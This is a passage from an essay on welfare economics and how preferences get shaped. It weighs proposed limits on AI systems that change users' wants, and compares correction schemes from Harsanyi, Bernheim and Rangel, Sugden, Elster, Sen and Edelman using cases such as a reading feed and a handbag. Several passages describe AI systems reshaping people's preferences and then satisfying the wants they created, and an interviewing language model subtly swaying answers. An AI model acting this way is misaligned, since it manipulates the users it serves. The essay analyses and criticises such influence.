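Some researchers think engineers should decide openly how a system may change people. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that people partly form their preferences through their dealings with tools, institutions and one another. They divide preferences into layers: momentary urges, practical goals, a person's sense of who she is, and her general values. In their model, as in Carroll and colleagues', the machine's actions change her preferences. Theirs also tracks her beliefs separately from her preferences, and it separates the machine's choices from the design of the service, such as how it frames options. People decide the design, so they remain responsible for its effects.

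Kanwal and Tran would let a machine try to improve a person's life only within certain limits, which the reading example can illustrate.

*Inner coherence* limits conflict between the layers. If the woman still thinks of herself as a reader while she spends every evening on the feed, the prompts have set her urges against her identity. But the formula measures only how much the layers disagree, so the machine could also reduce the disagreement by getting her to stop caring about being a reader.

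*Reflective endorsement* requires that she not reject what happened when she looks back on it. This has the same problem as using her final tastes, because a woman who now values the feed at 15 will probably approve of the prompts.

*Bounded influence* limits how far her preferences may move from where they would have been otherwise. The prompts changed her two values by 7 and 9, a distance of 16. Kanwal and Tran cap this distance at every moment, and also cap its total over time. They describe the first cap as a limit on speed, but the formula limits the distance itself, so with a cap of 10 she could never move by 16, however slowly. The cap on the total restricts lasting changes even more. A change of 16 that lasts ten months adds 160 to the total, so the piano lessons would count more against the cap the longer she went on enjoying them. Kanwal and Tran allow a different baseline in education,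 where an AI tutor might be compared with a human one, and this would make room for ordinary learning.

*Epistemic integrity* requires the machine not to increase factual errors that affect her preferences. It would rule out the false bookings and any advice that hid the dangers of smoking, but not a feed that was merely very entertaining.

*Empowerment under uncertainty* proposes that the machine keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants. That might mean leaving her some evenings without prompts, so that she does not lose the habit of reading before she has decided whether to keep it.

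Together these limits would catch much more than any one alone. For example, the machine could not easily wear away her identity as a reader without exceeding the cap on influence. Kanwal and Tran leave others to choose the size of the caps, the measure of distance and the comparison case, and acknowledge that each choice involves a value judgement. They also accept that comparing against no intervention would be wrong where a person's present wants are harmful, as in addiction.

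*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) proposes changing the measure of value. "Post-AGI" refers to an economy in which AI systems can do a large share of the intellectual work that people now do for pay. Ruan argues that the gap between price and benefit may then widen, partly because AI systems can alter people's choices while responding to them. A system could become very good at satisfying wants that it had helped to create or narrow. Ruan therefore defines a system's value as how much it adds to people's lasting capacity to flourish, compared with what would have happened without it. The definition takes account of who gains and of social and environmental limits. Prices and profits remain partial evidence of value.

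By this measure, the woman's enthusiasm for the feed would not settle whether the prompts had been good for her. An assessor would also ask whether she could still concentrate on a book, saw her friends as often, and could stop watching if she chose. The piano lessons would probably do well, since they teach her a new skill. This measure handles the two stories better than the sums did, but only by relying on a view of what a good life contains. Ruan deliberately gives no formula, and says that a legitimate procedure should decide which aspects of life count and which minimum levels must be met regardless of gains elsewhere. Marcuse's critics would ask who runs the procedure. It might overrule a person who would happily trade some concentration for a great deal of fun, much as his tribunal might have.

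### Advice changes wants too

Every teacher, doctor and friend who gives good advice changes what someone wants. Hayek made the same point against Galbraith when he argued that nobody wanted novels before somebody wrote them. A rule against AI systems influencing their users' preferences would stop them from teaching the piano, helping a drinker cut down, or explaining to the commuter why a slower train might suit her better. Carroll and colleagues observe that influence may be the main point of a tutoring or therapy program. Kanwal and Tran think preventing all influence is implausible anyway, because any design makes some choices easier than others.

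This defeats the case for a general ban, but it does not entitle a company to count the wants it has created as proof of its success. A company could let its system advise people without rewarding it for tastes it had changed. For example, it could leave a randomly chosen group without the prompts and judge the prompts by what that group wants. In the reading example, people in that group would still value reading at 10 and the feed at 6, so the company would record a loss of 4 from the prompts. The test would be less reliable where friends use the same service, because the people without prompts would still hear about the videos.

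The piano reminders would fail the same test, so the company would need other evidence in their favour, most obviously that the woman asked for them. She might sign up for the app because she wants to become someone who enjoys playing, whereas she never agreed to lose her taste for books. Asking people beforehand would allow much teaching and therapy, and would rule out most of what Williams and colleagues found. It works less well for wants that people cannot imagine until they have them. A boy who has never read a novel cannot ask for help in coming to love Trollope.

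## Ways of correcting observed preferences

A company that asks people's permission before changing their tastes still relies on what they want when it asks. Those wants may depend on false beliefs, on the wording of the question, or on having given up hope of anything better. Several economists and philosophers have therefore proposed filters, which keep a person's own wants as the standard but discount some of them. The filters are meant to repair step 3, the move from satisfying a preference to benefiting the person. They all require information that payment records don't contain.

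### What people would want if they knew more

In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi describes a man called Ron who has pneumonia. Medicine A is the best treatment and medicine B would be useless, but Ron believes B is best and asks for it. His actual preference is therefore for B, while his informed preference, the one he would have if he knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them, is for A. Harsanyi thought welfare economists should define utility by informed preferences, and he saw this as respecting Ron's own wants, corrected for his factual error.

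Nobody can observe an informed preference, and Harsanyi called it a theoretical construct. Economists can sometimes approximate one by telling people the facts and asking them again, or by observing what experts buy for themselves, such as which painkillers pharmacists choose.

Harsanyi's harder case is a drug addict, who has strong reasons to stop but also to continue, since he enjoys the drug and dreads withdrawal. Harsanyi thinks the addict's own considered judgement is the only guide to what is in his interest. If the addict decides after careful thought that he would be better off without the drug, and asks a doctor for help, then stopping is his real preference even if he goes on taking it. If he decides with equal care to continue, Harsanyi accepts that too. He cites Sigmund Freud, who refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he would rather think in torment than not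 think clearly, a preference that a doctor could not have inferred from medical facts.

To correct preferences for missing information, someone has to decide what the better-informed person would know, and different decisions give different results. A car salesman would tell a buyer about the engine, an environmentalist about the exhaust, and Marcuse about the overtime she will work to pay for the car. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object in *Full-Stack Alignment* that a theory of preferences cannot settle what counts as full information, so whoever makes the correction has to rely on a judgement from outside the theory. Too much information could also make the buyer a different person. Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, imagines knowing everything that is publicly available and so no longer wanting to read or learn. That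 lack of desire would not show whether learning is good for her now.

A defender can reply that the imagined reasoning should start from the person's present aims and leave the most basic ones unchanged, a restriction Thoma thinks the idea needs. This works for Ron, who wants to get well but is wrong about how. It works less well when the person's aims are themselves in dispute. If a campaign has given a man a lasting desire to outshine his neighbours, telling him more about cars will help him satisfy that desire. Using informed preferences therefore corrects well for false beliefs but does little about acquired tastes.

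Harsanyi added a further test to exclude "spurious" preferences. These include compulsions, such as washing one's hands dozens of times a day, and fashionable tastes that people pretend to have until they convince themselves. He admits that such people may no longer know what they really prefer, which makes the test hard for anyone else to apply.

### Counting only unambiguous choices

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, a paper they published in a journal the following year, avoid describing an imaginary person by working only with choices people make. They record each choice together with its setting, written (X, d). X is the set of options. The letter d stands for features that may affect the choice but should not matter to someone judging the result, such as the order of a list or a number that the chooser has just seen. Their rule is then:

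x is better for her than y if, in every accepted setting where both are available, she never chooses y.

If a person chooses x in some settings and y in others, the rule does not rank them. Suppose one of the students in the social security experiment would pay at most 16 dollars for the keyboard after writing down a low number and at most 56 after a high one. Below 16 dollars she always buys it, so buying is better for her. Above 56 she never does, so not buying is better. Between those prices the rule does not rank the two options, so her willingness to pay is a range. If the range were only 39 to 41 dollars, economists could still use a single figure without much error.

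The rule's rankings can never form a cycle. Suppose a were better than b, b better than c, and c better than a. A person offered all three must choose one, but each is an option she never chooses when one of the others is available. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other rule can rank more options without sometimes implying that a choice she made in an accepted setting was not the best for her.

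The result then depends on which settings to accept. Bernheim and Rangel would drop those in which a person misunderstood her options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step in front of cars because they look only to the left, though they know that the traffic comes from the right. This does not show that they prefer to be hit. Evidence of a misunderstanding might come from a simple test of what the person knew, or even from a brain scan. But if a man who understands his options chooses fruit the day before a dinner and cake at the dinner itself, his choices cannot show which of the two to respect. Asking him the day before which choice should count would not settle the matter, because his answer would be another choice made in advance.

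Advertising is harder to correct for. Suppose a man can choose between a sports drink and tap water both at his gym, which has posters for the drink, and in his kitchen, which has none.

| Accepted settings | What he chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gym and kitchen | The drink at the gym, water at home | No verdict |
| Kitchen only, because the posters misled him | Water | Water is better |
| Gym and kitchen, after the advertisements reach his phone | The drink in both | The drink is better |

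The only change between the first row and the last is that the campaign spread, yet the result went from no verdict to one that favours the maker. An economist could keep counting the earlier evenings at home, which would leave the result ambiguous, but a man who has seen the advertisements since childhood has had no such evenings. If the economist instead rejects every setting that the campaign has reached, no choices are left to judge by. For people with dementia, whose choices are nearly all suspect, Bernheim and Rangel suggest using the choices of similar people with sound judgement, but people similar to the gym member have seen the same advertisements, so their choices would be rejected too.

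The same difficulty affects Bernheim and Rangel's result about markets. They show that competitive markets are still efficient when consumers behave in almost any way, provided that firms maximise profits, there are no ordinary market failures, and economists count choices made in every setting. Efficiency here means that there is no feasible alternative that everybody unambiguously chooses over the present outcome. Confusion among consumers makes this standard easier to meet, because the more their choices conflict, the fewer alternatives everybody unambiguously chooses. The theorem is therefore a weak defence of an economy full of advertising. If economists exclude the settings in which firms manipulate people, as Bernheim and Rangel allow, the markets may be inefficient.

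Edelman and colleagues object that the choices don't show which features of a setting are irrelevant. Bernheim and Rangel largely accept this, but answer that economists who disagree about someone's welfare can at least identify the settings they disagree about and look for evidence on those. That is better than arguing about whether a want is authentic, though a liberal and a radical can still disagree about which settings should count.

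### Sugden and the inner rational agent

Behavioural economists often explain inconsistent choices as errors and try to recover the consistent preferences underneath. The economist Robert Sugden argues in *The Community of Advantage* (2018), as summarised by Thoma, that these underlying preferences do not exist. He says that behavioural economists imagine an "inner rational agent" trapped inside a faulty psychological shell.

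Sugden's main example is a shopper who tends to take whatever food is at eye level. In his account, the position of the food directs her attention, perhaps to the taste of a cake or to the healthiness of fruit, and she gives more weight to what she notices. The same process explains her choice whether she picks the cake or the fruit, and nothing in it suggests that a hidden part of her has a settled ranking that one of these choices contradicts. Even a perfect reasoner might decide differently when different things caught her attention, because her aims may not settle how much weight to give taste relative to health.

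Sugden would therefore stop ranking the cake against the fruit and judge her situation by her opportunities. If she gains options and loses none, she is better off. Lecouteux (2021), in *Reconciling normative and behavioural economics*, explains that competitive markets do well by this standard whether or not consumers are consistent, because in equilibrium nobody's opportunities can grow unless somebody else's shrink. Sugden addresses citizens who want to live together on acceptable terms, rather than a planner who would decide what is good for them. He makes an exception for people who admit they can't control themselves, such as heroin addicts, but thinks such cases are rare.

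By this criterion, a campaign that changes what people want without changing their options does them neither good nor harm. Many liberals would welcome that conclusion. But a product can also remove options. Edelman (2021), in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, points out that a company can make people need its product for something they could once do without it, such as a car to get to work or a certain dress to go out with friends. The shops then offer one more dress, but people can no longer go out in an old one without embarrassment. Whether their opportunities have grown depends on whether we count the dresses they can buy or the evenings out they can have. The criterion also gives no answer when people gain some options and lose others, as they do under most policies.

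Thoma grants much of what Sugden says about psychology but argues that Bernheim and Rangel's rule survives it. She draws on Bernheim's 2016 restatement, in which people have desires about features of things, such as taste, health and cost, and combine them into a preference only when they have to choose. If the shopper's desires are too vague to settle whether cake or fruit is better, neither choice is a mistake, and the rule rightly leaves them unranked. If the shopper takes the fruit wherever it is on the shelf, her desires probably favour it. Neither conclusion assumes a hidden agent with a complete ranking.

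Thoma's defence answers Sugden's charge well. It also moves the standard from preferences to the desires behind them, and an economy can shape those desires too. If years of advertisements have made a man care about prestige, then prestige is one of the features he wants, and an unambiguous choice of the prestigious car serves that desire. Gintis's question therefore remains, though this is not a fault in Thoma's argument, since she was replying to Sugden.

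### The fox and the grapes

The wants in these examples have mostly grown, but wants can also shrink, and then payments understate a loss. In an old fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used this as the model of an adaptive preference in a chapter of Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). If welfare is getting what one wants, the fox loses nothing by going without the grapes. But he thinks they are sour only because he cannot have them, so his opinion cannot justify keeping them from him.

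Elster objected to only some of the wants that fit a person's circumstances. A Stoic may deliberately train herself to want less, whereas the fox's mind changes without his noticing. Albert and Hahnel's far-sighted consumers, who let their expensive tastes wither, are closer to the Stoic. People also change their minds by learning, as when someone tries city life and finds that she prefers her village. Elster suggested distinguishing adaptive preferences by their tendency to reverse when the missing option becomes available. An economist could therefore offer the option and see whether people take it. This test is less conclusive for people who have gone without for forty years, since they may have lost the ability to enjoy what they missed.

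In their introduction, Sen and Williams separate the claim that a thing can matter only if somebody desires it from the claim that it matters in proportion to how strongly people desire it. Rejecting the second claim is enough to reject willingness to pay as a measure, even for someone who accepts the first. But accepting only the first has an odd consequence. A girl's schooling could remain very valuable as her wish for it fades, then become worthless when the last trace of the wish disappears. Sen and Williams also report a more radical objection, that a thing can be valuable even if nobody desires it. A person under an oppressive regime may lack the courage to desire freedom, or the experience to imagine it.

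Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum responded by measuring capabilities instead. A capability is something a person is really able to do or be, such as read, move about safely, or take part in politics. If two women eat the same very small amount, one because she is fasting and the other because she has no food, only the first is able to eat well. Researchers applying the approach need facts about schools, health, safety and law. A girl who has never wanted to learn to read still lacks the capability if there is no school she could attend.

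The capability approach goes further than filtering, because what people want is no longer the final standard. Somebody has to decide which capabilities matter. Nussbaum proposed a list of ten, while Sen preferred to leave the choice to public discussion. In such a discussion, people whose wants have adapted may leave out what they have stopped hoping for, and a philosopher's list may include things they would reject after trying them.

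### The charge of paternalism

An economist who sets aside Ron's request for medicine B corrects Ron's choice of means but not his aim of getting well. Thoma calls this means paternalism, and it is her main remaining worry about the approach she defends. If we defer to people even when they are wrong about what is ultimately good for them, it is unclear why we should stop deferring when they are wrong about how to achieve their aims.

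Whether to defer to Ron's mistaken preference depends partly on why we defer to people's preferences. If we defer because people usually know best about their own lives, that reason does not apply to pneumonia drugs, which a doctor knows more about. If we defer because the decision belongs to Ron, it is still his when he is mistaken, so the doctor should tell him the facts and let him choose. This is usually enough, because Ron will ask for medicine A once he knows about it.

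The charge of paternalism also depends on how someone uses the corrected preference. A minister who closes a casino overrules the gambler, and needs much better evidence than an economist who only declines to count the gambler's losses as a benefit to him. Lecouteux recounts that Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler argued in 2003 that paternalism is inevitable, because any arrangement of a shop influences what people buy. But even if influence is inevitable, it need not be paternalistic, since a manager who arranges food alphabetically is not judging anybody's welfare.

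The capability approach has a similar defence. A government that builds a school need not force adults to attend, and the fasting woman may go on fasting. This is a good reply to the complaint that Nussbaum wants to run people's lives, but a weaker one to taxpayers who would rather have had the money, or to parents whose children must attend by law. Villagers who would pay nothing for a school and a good deal for a football ground will get less of what they want if the government builds the school. Defenders have to say that the villagers bid so little partly because they have never had a school, and they can use Elster's test to check whether this is true.

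Lecouteux traces much of the disagreement to different ideas of what a person is. He argues that economists have defended the sovereignty of the *autonomous* consumer, but disagree about whether that consumer is a single consistent agent, a mind in conflict with itself, or a product of society and history. Economists with different views will recommend different policies for a person who overeats, even if they agree on all the facts about what that person eats.

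### Asking people what they care about

Some AI researchers want to collect more information about each choice instead of correcting the choice afterwards. In a 2021 draft, Edelman proposes counting only "meaningful choices", those that express the chooser's values. He defines a value as a habit of attention that someone adopts because she thinks it is part of living well. For example, a woman has a value if she tries to be honest with her friends because she thinks honesty is part of friendship. Choosing her words carefully at work only because her boss sacks people for imprecision would not count.

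Edelman proposes telling the careful speaker from the honest friend by asking each in an interview whether she would be glad to get the same results without the effort, or to hand the task to a clone. The careful speaker probably would, but the honest friend would want to go on doing it herself.

Edelman's main example is Janet, who takes a miserable job so that her children can eat and says she believes in taking responsibility for her family. An interviewer would ask what else she considered. If she was looking for ways to take responsibility, she will have thought of many different options, and her choice expresses that value. If she was looking for any job that paid, her list will be short, and Edelman would not count her choice in the employer's favour, because she prefers a situation in which she could choose by her values.

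This would stop a company from getting credit for leaving people with no alternative. But Janet's wages feed her children, and a welfare calculation that ignored her choice would also miss what she would lose if the employer closed. When someone makes such a choice, Edelman suggests asking whether she wishes her situation had been different, though he isn't sure how to include the answers in a calculation.

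The method would require knowing what people pay attention to, why, and which options they turned down. Edelman says he does not intend these interviews to collect data on the scale that governments or recommendation systems need. He also concedes that purchases have an advantage because anyone can make one, whereas his questions favour people who are introspective and good with words. The appendix meant for a sample interview contains only a note that it is still to be done.

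*Full-Stack Alignment*, published in December 2025 with Edelman as one of its lead authors, extends the idea to companies, markets and governments as well as AI systems. Edelman and colleagues argue that each level loses information about what people care about. A wish for meaningful connection becomes a count of daily users on a platform, and then a figure for quarterly revenue. They propose "thick models of value", which would record what someone values, why, and how her values support one another. They compare these models to a grammar, which restricts how people form sentences but not what they say. If a user asked for help with healthy living, an assistant built this way might find out whether she wanted joy in physical activity or better test results.

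Researchers have tested one part of the programme, a method called Moral Graph Elicitation. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. People who began with an instruction to follow the Bible, for example, came to say that the girl should be able to consult trusted people with more life experience. Participants then judged whether somebody would become wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation, and the researchers combined these judgements into a map. Edelman and colleagues report that 89 per cent of a representative sample of Americans thought the process and its result fair, even if their own value had not won.

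That is encouraging evidence that people who disagree can accept a common procedure. It does not show that an AI system guided by the map would make anyone's life go better, and the method does not cover how to turn the winning values into answers. The language model conducting the interviews may also influence the answers people give, since such models can be persuasive. Edelman and colleagues list how to tell moral help from subtle manipulation among their open questions.

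The economic proposals remain untested. In one, AI intermediaries would bargain on behalf of thousands of consumers and pay suppliers according to how much their customers flourished. A gym, for example, would earn money from its members' lasting vitality instead of from their fees. This would require a measure of vitality that the gym could not manipulate. Edelman and colleagues themselves describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few working examples.

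Edelman and colleagues' grammar is also less neutral than the comparison suggests. On one version, acquiring wealth cannot count as a value because it is only a means to other things, and in the interviews "pro-life" is treated as a slogan with something else behind it. Some people would say that these are the very things they value. Edelman and colleagues can answer that they openly take a position on what a value is, and that Harsanyi, and Bernheim and Rangel, need one too. This is fair, but they still rely on the kind of judgement they criticise in others.

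### One handbag

Marta sells office space. After seeing a fashion house's advertisements every day for a year, she buys its handbag for 900 euros. She could have bought a plain one for 100 and spent the rest on a week by the sea. When her friends tease her, she says that the bag will last for decades and that clients take her more seriously when she carries it.

Suppose an investigator establishes four facts. The plain bag would last just as long as the expensive one. Clients do treat her better when she carries the expensive bag. She chooses the expensive bag in the shop, online and at home, and still wants it after hearing about the plain one. But if clients treated her equally well whatever she carried, she would take the holiday instead.

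| Standard | Verdict on the purchase |
|---|---|
| Willingness to pay | Worth at least 900 euros to her |
| Informed preference | Good for her, since she still wants it once she knows the facts |
| Unambiguous choice | Better for her than the plain bag and the holiday |
| Opportunity | No ranking, since she could have had either |
| Capabilities | Depends on whether she could do her job with a plain bag |
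| Meaningful choice | Does not count, since the bag is a means to something else |

The verdicts differ on whether the clients' respect is a good reason to buy the bag. Harsanyi thinks it is, because he lists social status among the things people really want, and Marta is not deceiving herself about it. He would call her preference spurious only if she had talked herself into admiring the bag because fashionable people do. Bernheim and Rangel's rule gives the same result, because the clients' behaviour is a consequence of carrying the bag, not a distraction at the moment of choice.

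On Edelman's test, the same reason disqualifies the purchase, because Marta would be glad to have the respect without the bag and so is responding to pressure, much as Janet was. Someone who judges by capabilities would also look at the pressure. Sen used Adam Smith's example of the labourer who needed a linen shirt to appear in public without shame. If Marta could not keep her clients with a plain bag, the 900 euros are partly the price of an ability she might have had for 100 in another town. If a plain bag would lose her only a little admiration, it would hardly affect her capabilities.

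Suppose instead that she loves fine leatherwork, has visited workshops for years, and would want the bag even if no client ever saw it. Her choice would then be meaningful, and it would still pass both Harsanyi's test and Bernheim and Rangel's test.

The advertising made no difference to any of these verdicts. Every row of the table would be the same if Marta had first seen the bag on a stranger's arm and everything else about her and her clients were unchanged. Of the four senses of "manufactured", the filters come closest to testing whether she would disown her want, and none of them depends on who profited from causing it. The campaign would matter to Harsanyi if it had left her with a false belief, and to Bernheim and Rangel if there were evidence that it had confused her when she chose. A campaign that contained no lies and gave her, her clients and everyone she knows the same lasting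 taste would pass both tests.
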